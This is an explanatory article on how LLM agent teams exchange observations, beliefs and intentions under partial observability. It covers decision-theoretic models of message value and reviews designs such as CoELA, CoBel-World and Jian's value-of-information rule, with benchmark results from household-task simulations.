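# Messages between LLM agents: sharing observations, beliefs and intentions

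## What can an LLM agent tell its teammates?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly reads a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. An agent team is two or more such agents that share one goal and receive one score for the joint result. Developers often build teams because a single agent cannot see enough. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of robots with different sensors and of coding agents that each read different files because the whole codebase will not fit into one model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

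Each member of such a team sees only part of the situation, a condition known as partial observability. The facts that an agent cannot see directly make up the hidden state, and they may be hidden by walls, distance or privacy. In one task from the benchmark *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five agents must agree on a twenty-minute meeting slot, although each can read only its own calendar and is not allowed to disclose it in full. Together the agents have all the information they need, but whether they find the slot depends on what they write to each other.

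### Two agents and a table to set

Researchers often study this problem in simulated homes, where they can control what each agent has seen. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives its agent, CoELA, chores such as setting up a dinner table. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) starts its two agents in different rooms and hides the contents of unopened cupboards.

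Under those conditions, a simple chore becomes a communication problem. For example, two agents must bring two plates and two forks to the dining table. One starts in the kitchen and the other in the dining room. The kitchen agent has opened the cupboard to the left of the sink, seen four plates and closed the door. The position of the plates is part of the hidden state for the dining-room agent, and would still be hidden if it walked into the kitchen, because the cupboard door is shut. Neither agent knows where the forks are.

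The kitchen agent could now send any of these:

- an observation: "There are four plates in the closed cupboard to the left of the kitchen sink."
- a belief: "The forks are probably in one of the kitchen drawers, about 70 per cent."
- an intention: "I am taking two plates to the table now."

With the observation, the dining-room agent can walk straight to the right cupboard. It can also use the fact in ways the sender didn't anticipate, for instance if the team later needs a third plate for bread.

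The belief is harder to use well. The dining-room agent should try the kitchen drawers before the bathroom, but it cannot tell what the 70 per cent is based on. The sender may have glimpsed a cutlery tray in a half-open drawer, which would be new information. But if the figure reflects only the general habit of keeping cutlery in kitchens, the dining-room agent already knew that and should not count it twice.

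If the kitchen agent says it intends to get the plates, the dining-room agent can look for forks instead. But the message doesn't include the plates' location, so if the kitchen agent gets diverted, the dining-room agent has to search for them from scratch.

Household agents of this kind usually store what they know in a world graph, a record of where rooms, furniture and objects are. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür track two sets for each agent: the things it has seen itself, and a larger set that adds the things its partner has mentioned. After the kitchen agent's first message, the plates are in the dining-room agent's larger set but not among the things it has seen. The distinction matters if somebody moves the plates, because a report can go out of date without the recipient noticing.

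Some systems drop the distinction. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) uses PARTNR, a benchmark of household tasks done by a robot and a simulated human. In one of its conditions, two agents in the same room automatically synchronise their world graphs. The exchange carries only the positions and states of objects, never plans, and doesn't record who sent the information, so an agent cannot tell what it saw from what it received. The dining-room agent would learn about the cupboard this way, but not that its partner is about to fetch the plates.

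### Observation, belief and intention, and where they blur

Hu, Huang and colleagues set out this three-way division in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024, revised 2026). They define observations as the raw, local signals that an agent perceives. A belief is an inference about the hidden state, or a probability distribution over it, based on the agent's observations and prior knowledge. In their example, an agent sees scattered leaves and tree trunks and concludes that there is enough wood nearby. An intention is a planned action or subgoal. Sharing intentions helps to stop two agents from doing the same job or competing for the same resource.

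These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. Hu and colleagues note that practical systems summarise observations before sending them, because raw perception is mostly redundant. A summary already contains inference. "Nothing useful in the hallway" depends on the sender's view of what the team will find useful, which may be wrong. Even "four plates" depends on the sender having recognised the objects as plates.

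Labels in the literature can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues gave one of their comparison planners a template for "belief sharing", but its messages simply list what the planner found in the room and cupboards it has just checked, which are observations by the survey's definition.

A recommended action combines a belief with part of a plan. "You should get the plates from the kitchen" implies that the plates are there, that the recipient is well placed to fetch them, and that the sender will presumably do something else. A recommendation also leaves out how confident the sender is. An agent that is 55 per cent sure an object is in a drawer and an agent that is 95 per cent sure will both recommend that drawer. Two agents may also prefer the same action for different reasons, as Shi and colleagues point out.

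Other messages fit none of the classes. "Have you seen any forks?" is a request. It states no observation, belief or plan, although the recipient can infer that the sender has found no forks and is probably looking for some. Current agents write such messages unprompted. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five identical agents a mathematical task and a message board that nobody told them to use. They labelled each utterance by its function, using a scheme from dialogue research that allows several labels per utterance. Google's Argon 4 issued directives in 18 per cent of its utterances, including a plea to hold back queries until screening results came in. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 made assertions in 92 per cent of its utterances and made no requests.

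It seems best to treat observation, belief and intention as kinds of content, and one message may carry several of them. Whether the agent uses that content to report, ask, propose or promise is a separate matter.

### A team with costly messages

Decision theory offers a standard model for working out what a message is worth. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, set it out for teams in general, well before anyone built such teams from language models. At each moment the world is in some state *s*, which here covers the position of every plate, fork and agent. Each agent *i* receives a private observation *oᵢ*, sends a message *mᵢ* and takes an action *aᵢ*. The joint action *a* moves the world to a new state with some probability, and the whole team receives a single reward:

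*R(s, a, m) = R_action(s, a) + R_message(s, m)*, where *R_message(s, m) ≤ 0*.

In every round, an agent observes, updates its belief state, sends a message, reads the others' messages, updates its belief state again and then acts. The belief state is the agent's full history of observations and received messages, and the agent's beliefs in the narrower sense above are based on it. The team's problem is to find rules for communicating and acting that maximize the expected sum of rewards.

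This argument assumes that a message does not itself change the world and that the reward for sending one is never positive. A message can therefore be worth sending only if it changes a teammate's belief state and, through that, something the teammate later does. If the recipient would have done the same thing anyway, the message was wasted, even if it was true and well written.

Suppose the kitchen has eight closed cupboards, the plates are equally likely to be in any of them, and opening a cupboard or sending a message takes one step. If the dining-room agent has to fetch the plates, it will open 4.5 cupboards on average without help. If the kitchen agent shares its observation of where the plates are, the dining-room agent opens only one, so a one-step message saves 3.5 steps. With two cupboards, the average search takes 1.5 openings, so the message saves only half a step and it is better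 not to send it. If the kitchen agent intends to carry the plates itself, its partner doesn't need their location, but sharing that intention could save the partner a wasted trip.

Agents have to choose what to send only because of the cost term. Pynadath and Tambe prove that without it, a team can do no better than to have every agent send its complete observation every time. Agents that hold all the observations can work out what each teammate would have sent under a terser scheme and act as they would have acted then, so they never do worse. The proof assumes an idealised team whose messages arrive instantly and intact, and whose agents remember everything and share the same model of the task.

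### What a message costs

The most visible drawback of sending a message is the time it takes. Zhang and colleagues adapt the formal model to LLM agents by making "send a message" one of the actions an agent chooses between. In their version of the table-setting chore, each message uses up one of 250 time steps and may contain at most 500 characters, so an agent can't carry plates while it is writing. Other designs are possible. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür test one arrangement in which a message replaces a physical action and another in which an agent can send a message along with the action without using an extra step.

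Communication also uses tokens, which are the usual measure of its overhead. Chu and colleagues count the tokens that agents write to one another, excluding private reasoning, and report the score achieved per thousand tokens. Writing more does not reliably improve the result. On their question-answering task, agents driven by GPT-5-nano wrote 567 tokens per problem in free conversation and scored 43.4 out of 100. When the agents had to use typed messages (requests for information, evidence, final answers), they wrote 155 tokens and scored 49.7.

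The classical model leaves out the attention that a message takes up. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a message as the recipient's gain minus a burden, which includes the effort of parsing the message and the distraction of irrelevant content. As evidence of this burden, the paper reports tests of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that had to pick the right target and type of action at each step of a task. On ContextBench, which tests the handling of code context, the model succeeded in 63.3 per cent of steps from its own limited view, 29.4 per cent when it received everything the better-informed agent had, and 77.5 per cent when it received a short message from a larger model.

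Even a short message can hurt performance. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use, the small model reached 88.9 per cent using only its own view, and the same kind of message lowered that to 65.3 per cent. This fits the formal model well, because the recipient had little to gain from the message but still bore its burden.

### Three questions to ask of any message

A team of LLM agents can have all the facts and still get the answer wrong. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates the possible causes using three requirements. The message must contain what is needed (sufficiency), the sender must pick the right content (selection), and the recipient must be able to use it (utilisation).

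A sufficient message lets the recipient decide as well as it could with all the sender's evidence. "The plates are in the kitchen" is insufficient if the kitchen has eight cupboards and the sender knows which one holds the plates. Even honest, accurate messages can give the recipient no useful information. In Chu and Shen's example, one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Whichever type each agent has seen, it correctly estimates a 50 per cent chance that the order was filled correctly. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they could settle the question by telling each other the connector types.

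Choosing what to report can be hard even when a sufficient message would be easy to write. The kitchen agent may have seen forty objects, and the ones worth mentioning depend on what its partner is looking for, which the agent may not know. Some senders choose and phrase messages much better than others. When Xie and colleagues had a second copy of the small model write the messages in the ContextBench test, instead of the larger model, the recipient's success rate dropped from 77.5 to 56.5 per cent, which is lower than with no message.

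The recipient also has to use the message. Chu and Shen sent an agent a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, along with the number of the entry to look up. The agent gave the right answer in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 with a reasoning limit eight times as large. Xie and colleagues note that a recipient can fail to register the content, or register it and still not take the right action. For example, a dining-room agent that has never entered the kitchen might have no kitchen in its world graph, and so nowhere to record "the cupboard to the left of the sink". Or it might record the cupboard correctly and carry on searching the sideboard.

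Chu and Shen find out which requirement a team has failed by checking which facts reached the final decision-maker. They also give the same model all the private evidence and compare its answers with the best answers that evidence allows, which they can calculate because they generate the cases from known probabilities. If enough facts arrived and the answer still falls short, missing information cannot fully explain the failure, and a longer message would not necessarily help.

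## How does an agent decide what to say?

Pynadath and Tambe's model gives the condition under which a message is worth sending, but a language model does not calculate expected rewards unless its developers make it. In practice, developers write prompts and code that determine when an agent sends a message and what it contains. The four designs below date from 2023 to 2026. The earliest leaves almost all of these decisions to the language model. Later ones add a written record of what the agent knows, then a record of what its partner knows, and finally a calculation of what each message would be worth.

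### CoELA: draft first, then send or act

Zhang and colleagues built CoELA in 2023 and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4. At every step the agent goes through five modules:

1. Perception turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions.
2. Memory stores a map, the progress of the task, the agent's own state, its partner's state when last seen, and the most recent actions and messages.
3. Communication asks GPT-4 to write a message.
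4. Planning asks GPT-4 to choose the next action.
5. Execution carries out the choice with ordinary path-finding code.

CoELA generates a message by giving GPT-4 the task rules, the goal, a text description of the stored state, and the recent actions and dialogue. The prompt ends with a note that the message should be accurate, helpful and brief. The dialogue opens with two messages that Zhang and colleagues wrote, in which each agent promises to report the goal objects it finds and the subgoals it finishes, and to ask for help when necessary. These messages steer the model towards observations, progress reports and requests.

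The draft then becomes one entry in a list of available actions, alongside others such as exploring the living room or opening a cabinet. GPT-4 reasons in text and picks one. The agent sends the draft only if GPT-4 picks it, and sending it uses that step.

In one of the published prompts, Alice and Bob must find five items of food and drink and put them on the kitchen table. Alice is in the kitchen with nine unopened containers and can see Bob there holding an apple. Her draft message asks Bob to put the apple on the table and search the bedroom while she searches the rest of the kitchen. GPT-4 chooses to open the next cabinet instead of sending the message. That seems right, because Bob had already told her that he would check the bathroom and bedroom next, so the message would have changed little.

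Zhang and colleagues also gave messages to a conventional planner, a search program with no language model, so that people could compare the two kinds of partner. It used three fixed templates:

| Template | When the planner sends it | What it contains | What the recipient does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | It has put a goal object in place | The object and its new position | Marks that subgoal as done |
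| Intent | It has switched to a new subgoal | The subgoal, and whether it has found the object yet | Avoids choosing the same subgoal |
| Belief | It has entered a new room | Goal objects found, and containers that held none | Updates its estimate of where things are, as if it had seen them itself |

The planner can merge several templates into one message to save steps. The templates are an early form of typed message, and they fix both the sender's wording and the recipient's response. GPT-4 gets no such rules, so it has to work out when to send a report and how to respond to one. But the templates are cruder in that they don't account for what the recipient already knows, and the recipient doesn't record that a fact came from another agent.

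### What CoELA gained, and what its messages added

The first test environment, Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH), has ten episodes of household chores, each with three to five objects to put in place. Agents receive either a list of the objects in their room or camera images. The second, ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT), has twelve episodes in which agents carry ten objects to a goal position within 3,000 frames of simulated time. An agent can hold two things at once, so it does better if it finds a container. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests in May 2023:

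| Team | C-WAH with object lists (steps) | C-WAH with camera images (steps) | TDW-MAT (objects delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conventional planner | 111 | 141 | 53% |
| Two conventional planners | 75 | 103 | 79% |
| One planner and one CoELA agent | 59 | 94 | 86% |
| Two CoELA agents | 57 | 92 | 86% |

Zhang and colleagues measure efficiency as the improvement over a single planner. With object lists, adding a second planner gives an improvement of 33 per cent and adding a CoELA agent gives 45 per cent, while two CoELA agents together reach 49 per cent. The CoELA agents went through the test set only once because GPT-4 was expensive, so the difference between 57 steps for two CoELA agents and 59 for the mixed pair means little.

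These gains did not depend much on messages. When Zhang and colleagues switched off communication between two CoELA agents, they found no significant difference. They attribute this to the step that sending a message takes and the difficulty of modelling a partner accurately. Some messages presumably helped while others wasted time. Memory mattered far more, as agents without it needed nearly twice as many steps.

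Replacing GPT-4 with ChatGPT raised the average from 57 to 80 steps. ChatGPT made more reasoning errors and sent more messages, most of them useless.

Messages helped more when the partner was human. In 80 trials on the same chores, eight people finished more slowly with a CoELA agent that could not communicate than with one that could, and they trusted it less (4.7 against 6.3 out of 7).

In one of CoELA's recorded failures, the sender, Alice, saw Bob with a container in one hand and a target object in the other, concluded that he might not know how to use containers, and sent him instructions. Bob was already putting the object in the container. Alice's memory held his position and what he was carrying, but not what he was doing.

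*Improving Cooperation in Collaborative Embodied AI* (Hima Jacob et al., 2025) later ran CoELA on four other models with revised prompts that encouraged shorter messages about actions. Llama 3.1's step count fell from 79.0 to 64.6, but the gains were uneven across models. The planning prompts also changed, so the gains can't be attributed to the messages alone. CoELA now serves mainly as a baseline. For example, *LLawCo* (2026) reports better results than CoELA on a dialogue version of PARTNR, using agents trained to cooperate.

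### Writing down beliefs before speaking

Ordinary code maintains most of the memory in CoELA, but in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), the language model maintains the record.

The three agents search five connected rooms for five bombs. Each bomb needs one to three wire cutters of different colours, applied in the right order, and each agent carries two of the three colours. An agent sees the contents of its own room and its teammates' locations, but not what they do or find. In every round it takes one action and can send a text message to both teammates. Sending a message doesn't use up the action, so the agent has little reason to stay silent, but it still has to decide what to say.

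Each agent's prompt held only the previous two rounds, within a limit of 4,096 tokens, so agents without a belief state forgot which bombs they had inspected. In the belief-state version, each agent started with a belief state, a written description of the game covering the current room, its teammates' locations, the room connections, each bomb's location and colour sequence, and everyone's tools. It rewrote this text after each observation, then used it to choose an action and write a message. For example, when agent Alpha inspected bomb 1, it changed the bomb's sequence from unknown to red.

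Teams of GPT-4 agents scored the maximum 90 points with or without the belief state, but the belief state cut the average number of rounds from 28.3 to 12.3 and raised the share of actions that the game allowed from 71.8 to 86.1 per cent. Agents trained by reinforcement learning for 45 million time steps needed 11.0 rounds, and a central planner with full information needed 6.0.

Li and colleagues also questioned the agents during the game to test their theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and believe. Human annotators who could see the whole game judged the answers. With the belief state, accuracy rose from 80.0 to 97.2 per cent on questions about what the agent itself knew, and from 60.0 to 80.1 per cent on questions about what a teammate knew. On the hardest questions, about what a teammate thought the agent knew, it rose only from 64.3 to 69.4 per cent.

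It is hard to tell how much of this came from better messages, because the experiment had three trials per condition and no condition without messages. An agent that remembers the bomb sequences will make fewer mistakes even if it says nothing useful to its teammates. Current models can also keep a far longer history in context, so they have less need for a summary to replace lost facts.

A written belief state lists where the teammates are and which tools they hold, but not what they know, which Li and colleagues propose adding as a next step. The belief state also doesn't stop an agent from announcing a plan that it cannot carry out. In one game, Alpha told its teammates that it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach. Its teammates might then assume that it knew what was in that room.

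*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how agents handle private information in conversation, includes one method that updates a structured belief state each turn and another that reanalyses the whole transcript each turn. Reanalysing takes more computation as the conversation gets longer, but it avoids carrying forward errors that can persist in the belief state.

### CoBel-World: speak when plans seem to clash

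*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the record to what the partner believes. Its system, CoBel-World, stores beliefs as short formal statements. "Alice BELIEVE Bob HOLD banana" records something Alice has seen. "Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom" records what Alice thinks Bob knows, for example because Bob has just told her about the apple. Before the task begins, the two agents agree on the types of statement they will use, with one drafting a list and the other checking it.

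During the task, the language model works through these steps:

1. It updates the agent's own beliefs from what the agent sees and reads.
2. It goes through the dialogue from the partner's side and lists what the partner can have learned from it.
3. It makes a plan for the agent and guesses the three best plans open to the partner.
4. It looks for plans that collide, such as both agents exploring the same living room, and for important facts that only one agent has.
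5. It sends a message only if the mismatch looks serious. The prompt tells it to tolerate minor gaps.

In CoBel-World, a message must contain the facts that only the sender knows and the sender's plan, so agents share observations and intentions. Each agent keeps its guesses about the hidden state and its partner private, and uses them only to decide whether to speak and which facts to include. Wang and colleagues describe the way these guesses are updated as Bayesian in style, but the stored statements carry no probabilities, so an agent that is fairly sure where an apple is stores the same line as one that is certain.

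In the latest version of the paper, Wang and colleagues compare CoBel-World with CoELA, with conventional planners, and with CaPo, a system in which agents hold several rounds of discussion when certain events occur. They report 64 to 79 per cent fewer message tokens and a 4 to 28 per cent gain in task efficiency over the strongest baseline. On C-WAH with object lists and the model GPT-4o, the averages per episode were:

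| System | Steps | Message tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CoELA | 60.5 | 993 |
| CaPo | 59.9 | 11,324 |
| CoBel-World | 52.3 | 314 |

CaPo's agents wrote more than eleven times as much as CoELA's and saved about half a step.

The full results vary more than the headline ranges. CoBel-World used between about 61 per cent fewer message tokens than CoELA, with Qwen3-32B on TDW-MAT, and about 84 per cent fewer, with DeepSeek V3.2 on the camera version of C-WAH. With Qwen3-32B on that camera version, CoBel-World took 99.3 steps, only slightly fewer than the 101.6 taken by two conventional planners that use no language model.

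The token count also covers only tokens generated for communication. Steps 1 to 4 all require private calls to the language model, so a CoBel-World agent may well use more tokens in total than a CoELA agent. The extra calls make sense if messages are the scarce resource, as they are when each one takes a time step, but less sense if the developer is paying for every token.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. On C-WAH with object lists and GPT-4o, the full system took 52 steps. Replacing the formal statements with ordinary prose raised that to 55, and removing the belief updates, predictions and clash check raised it to 68, which is worse than CoELA. Reasoning about the partner therefore seems to help much more than the notation, although the test set has only ten episodes. It helps even when only one agent does it. On TDW-MAT, two CoELA agents delivered 63 per cent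 of the objects, one of each delivered 73 per cent, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80 per cent.

The recorded failures are instructive because a mistake at any step can spoil the message:

- Alice wrote that she would continue exploring the office and then take objects to the bed. From this, Bob wrongly recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office.
- Alice's stored state correctly put Bob in an office, and she still chose to go there.
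- Bob announced a plan to put a loaf of bread into an orange.

Wang and colleagues list a fourth failure that looks more debatable. The system guessed that the partner would go to the kitchen because food is usually there, and they count this as an error because nothing in the experiment's instructions supported it. But they and Zhang and colleagues both describe TDW-MAT as placing objects where common sense would expect them, so the guess may have been a good one.

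Alice's trip to the office fits a wider pattern. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that know what others believe can use that knowledge. On matched scheduling problems, a Claude model identified every agent's beliefs correctly but produced the best plan given those beliefs in only 67.9 per cent of cases. In household tasks, giving the correct beliefs to a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters raised its success rate from 55 to 75 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter version answered every question about the supplied beliefs correctly but completed only 20 per cent of the matching tasks. An agent with an accurate record of its partner's beliefs may therefore still fail to send a sensible message.

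### Sending what would improve the recipient's decision

CoBel-World uses a language model to judge whether a mismatch is serious. Jian (2026), in *Where Do You Mean?*, instead calculates how much a piece of information would improve decisions. This way of valuing information comes from decision theory of the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (2026) uses it to decide when an LLM agent should communicate with its user. Jian applies it to teams of robots with different abilities. An overhead observer can see the target object but cannot pick it up, a picker can lift it but may not see it, and a carrier can take it to the goal but cannot load it. The picker needs to know where the target is, but the carrier has little use for that and needs to know whether its basket is full.

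For a piece of evidence *e*, Jian defines its worth to a particular recipient as

*Δ(e) = max_a Q(b′, a) − max_a Q(b, a)*

Here *b* is the recipient's current belief, *b′* is its belief after receiving *e*, and *Q(b, a)* is the team's expected return if a recipient with belief *b* takes action *a*. Each *max* picks the recipient's best action under the corresponding belief. If the evidence changes neither the best action nor its expected return, *Δ* is zero, however surprising the evidence is.

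Suppose the recipient is the dining-room agent, which has to fetch forks that are in either the sideboard or a kitchen drawer. The team earns 20 points when the forks reach the table and loses one point per step. Each place takes five steps, so the team ends up with 15 points if the agent's first guess is right and 10 if it has to visit both. The agent thinks the sideboard is 60 per cent likely. Going there first has an expected return of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13, while trying the drawer first gives 12, so it will start with the sideboard.

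The kitchen agent has seen the forks in the drawer. If it says so and the recipient believes it, the recipient goes straight to the drawer and expects 15 points. *Δ* is 15 − 13 = 2, so a message that takes one step is worth sending.

Two variations show how the test behaves:

| Situation | Expected return before the message | Expected return after | *Δ* | Steps actually saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
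| Both places 5 steps away, recipient 60% sure of the sideboard | 13 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Both places 5 steps away, recipient 90% sure of the drawer | 14.5 | 15 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sideboard 2 steps away, drawer 8, recipient 60% sure of the sideboard | 14.8 | 12 | −2.8 | 2 |

In the second row, the recipient would have gone to the drawer anyway, so the sender should keep quiet. The third row shows a problem with the formula as written. The forks turn out to be in the more distant place, so the recipient's expectations fall from 14.8 to 12 and *Δ* is negative, even though the message saves it a wasted trip to the sideboard.

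The formula compares what the recipient expects before and after the message. A sender who already knows where the forks are should instead compare what will happen if it speaks with what will happen if it doesn't. (The two measures agree on average, over everything the sender might have seen. They can differ for any particular piece of evidence.)

Jian's rule for choosing actions avoids the problem. At each decision, the agent lists its possible physical actions, messages and clarifying questions, along with staying silent. It estimates the team's return from each option, subtracts the option's cost, and chooses the option with the highest score. It bases these estimates on its own beliefs and its model of the recipient. The value of a message is its score minus the score of staying silent. In the third row, this is 12 − 10 = 2 points before the cost of the message, so the kitchen agent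 should speak.

A calculation like this needs many inputs. Jian's system approximates the recipient's beliefs with a small sample of possibilities and looks only one high-level action ahead. An agent that receives a message treats it as possibly wrong and weights it by how reliable the sender has been with that type of message.

None of this has experimental support yet, as Jian's paper describes work in progress. A scripted run has completed two deliveries in simulation, which shows that the simulated robots work but does not test the communication rule. Jian plans to compare the rule with always broadcasting, always asking, and asking whenever uncertainty is high, on at least 50 matched scenes per main condition.

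### How much must the sender know about the recipient?

The designs make very different demands on the sender:

| Design | What prompts a message | What the sender tracks about the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | A set event, such as a new subgoal | Nothing |
| CoELA | GPT-4 prefers the draft to every physical action | Where it last saw the recipient, what the recipient was holding, and their past dialogue |
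| Written belief state | Each round offers a free message | Location and tools |
| CoBel-World | Plans or knowledge seem to clash seriously | What the recipient has learned from the dialogue, and its likely plans |
| Jian's rule | The expected gain exceeds the cost | Beliefs, abilities and readiness, and how the recipient would respond to the message |

An agent that models its recipient in more detail can choose its messages more precisely, but it also has more ways to be wrong and may withhold a message that the recipient needs. If the kitchen agent in the fork example wrongly thinks that its partner is 90 per cent sure of the drawer, it will stay silent, and the partner will waste five steps on the sideboard. An agent using the belief template would have reported the forks regardless, although fixed rules like this also send messages to recipients who don't need them.

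However, the sender rarely needs a precise model of the recipient. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) treats the sender as uncertain about the recipient's type, and proves that learning more about it has value only if that changes which message is best. With both places five steps away, a recipient that is 60 per cent sure of the sideboard and one that is 95 per cent sure will both go there first, and the same message saves each of them five steps. The kitchen agent would gain nothing by asking how sure its partner is, because it only has to predict where its partner will look first. Szlatincsán and colleagues caution that an agent can often make such predictions correctly without deep insight into its partner, just because the partner is carrying on with what it was already doing.

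Predicting the recipient's response is harder when the recipient is a language model, because its answers can change for reasons unrelated to a message's content. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) examines a common way of estimating how much messages could help, which counts a question as correct if the recipient answers it correctly either with or without its teammate's message. A large gain over the recipient's score alone looks like evidence that the messages are needed.

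The researchers then replaced the real messages with two uninformative inputs: the same question with its answer options reordered, and a message written for a different question. In six of seven test populations, the ideal chooser did at least as well with these as with the real messages. A developer testing whether a message improves a recipient's decision should therefore also test the effect of an irrelevant message.

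## When does sharing observations help a team?

Sharing observations is easiest to justify when sending messages carries no penalty. Pynadath and Tambe proved that, in this case, no scheme does better than having every agent send its complete observation at every step, even if the scheme lets agents stay silent or lie.

This result assumes, among other idealised conditions, that the agents share a model of the task, including what each teammate can see and the rules by which it chooses its messages and actions. Because the team settles these rules in advance, an agent that has everyone's observations can also work out what everyone will do next, so nobody needs to announce a plan.

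### Planning as one mind

Free sharing also makes planning easier. Pynadath and Tambe ask how hard it is to decide whether any set of rules lets a team reach a given total reward within a fixed number of steps:

| | Messages impossible or costly | Messages free |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled observations reveal the full state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Pooled observations leave part of it hidden | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

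A computer can solve a P-complete problem in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, but no algorithm can do this for NEXP-complete problems. Planning for a single agent with an incomplete view is PSPACE-complete, which puts it between the two in difficulty.

The difference arises because an agent without its teammate's observations must choose actions that suit everything the teammate might have seen. The teammate's choices depend on the agent's in the same way, so a planner can't choose the best actions for each situation separately. Once the agents pool their observations, they all know which situation the team is in and can pick the best joint action for it, as a single agent controlling all of them would. Even then, the P-complete case can be impractical to solve, because the problem's size includes the number of possible states. Five objects that could each be on any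 of 56 pieces of furniture give about 550 million states.

Raw observations are as good as any other message language if the pooled observations reveal the full state and every message reduces the team's reward by the same amount. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) considers two robots that must meet on a grid, where each knows only its own coordinates. If the robots exchange coordinates, they know the full state, so no other message could tell them more, and a shorter message would reduce the reward just as much.

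The argument fails when messages differ in cost. A robot might do better to send one coordinate, or its distance from a landmark, if that costs less and is just as useful. Messages between LLM agents normally differ in cost because they are billed by the token. Even when all messages cost the same, deciding when to send one is as hard in the worst case as planning without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein also assume that the agents can plan together in full before they start, but LLM agents rarely do this in any detail.

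### A lossless exchange between two household agents

Szlatincsán and colleagues came close to testing free sharing with LLM agents. The tasks in their PARTNR experiments include moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen, in homes that average about 12 rooms. The robot and the simulated human both know the rooms and furniture from the start but have to find the objects. Each has its own LLM planner, which writes brief reasoning and names one action, such as exploring a bedroom or picking up a cup. Ready-made simulator routines carry out the action. Both agents can move objects, but only the human can also clean, fill, pour and switch things on or off. The episode ends when both agents declare they have finished.

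PARTNR's standard version with partial observability lets the robot use the human's perception as well as its own. Szlatincsán and colleagues removed this advantage, so that each agent's world graph recorded only what that agent had seen. They then added two channels, which work only while the agents are in the same room:

- Object knowledge: the two world graphs synchronise automatically, as described earlier.
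- Partner view: the planner reads a short description of what its partner is visibly doing, such as walking in the hallway or picking up an apple. The agent also records the objects that its partner can see at that moment.

The third ingredient is partner prediction, in which the planner must name its partner's next action before choosing its own. Turning each ingredient on or off gives eight conditions. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran all eight on 1,000 tasks with each of four planners: Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. With one run per combination, each success rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

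The object exchange takes no time and never garbles anything, so real messages with the same content could at best match it. Agents that talk freely in PARTNR have to word their own reports and interpret their partner's, so they may do worse.

### Less searching, less duplicated work

Without partner prediction, the results were as follows. Wasted effort is the number of unnecessary rearrangements as a share of all actions.

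| Planner | Measure | Neither channel | Object knowledge | Partner view | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Success | 60.9% | 54.3% | 58.8% | 62.3% |
| | Steps | 4,214 | 4,914 | 4,022 | 3,781 |
| | Wasted effort | 62.3% | 69.6% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama 70B | Success | 76.0% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| | Steps | 3,056 | 3,041 | 3,425 | 3,095 |
| | Wasted effort | 39.4% | 43.0% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
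| Gemini | Success | 80.4% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| | Steps | 4,118 | 3,081 | 3,193 | 2,911 |
| | Wasted effort | 44.3% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | Success | 82.3% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 82.4% |
| | Steps | 3,857 | 2,951 | 3,112 | 2,794 |
| | Wasted effort | 38.2% | 34.8% | 28.1% | 27.5% |

Object knowledge alone shortened episodes by 25 per cent for Gemini and 23 per cent for DeepSeek, and hardly changed their success rates. An agent that learns the cups' locations doesn't have to search for them, but it would usually have found them anyway. The partner view reduced wasted effort for all four planners, because an agent that sees its partner carrying a cup has a reason to leave that cup alone.

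Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that object knowledge mainly improves efficiency and the partner view mainly improves the quality of the work, but their table shows exceptions. The partner view also cut Gemini's steps by 22 per cent and DeepSeek's by 19 per cent, while object knowledge did not reduce the 70B model's steps. The success rates of the three stronger planners changed by at most 1.5 points, which is within the noise of single runs.

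For Gemini and DeepSeek, the two channels overlapped, and using both saved only a little more time than using one. An agent can infer that its partner is dealing with an apple by seeing the partner pick it up, or by noticing that the apple has moved when the agent hasn't touched it. The experiment can't fully separate the two channels, because the partner view also gives the agent some object knowledge by adding whatever the partner can currently see.

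The time savings came mostly at the end of the task. The robot usually finished first, probably because many of the human's jobs have to wait until somebody has moved an object into place (the human can't wash a plate until it reaches the sink). With both channels on, the share of the human's planning that took place after the robot had finished fell from 36.3 to 20.5 per cent for Gemini and from 28.0 to 17.1 per cent for DeepSeek. The division of labour barely changed, and the robot completed between 52 and 61 per cent of the subtasks in all 32 runs.

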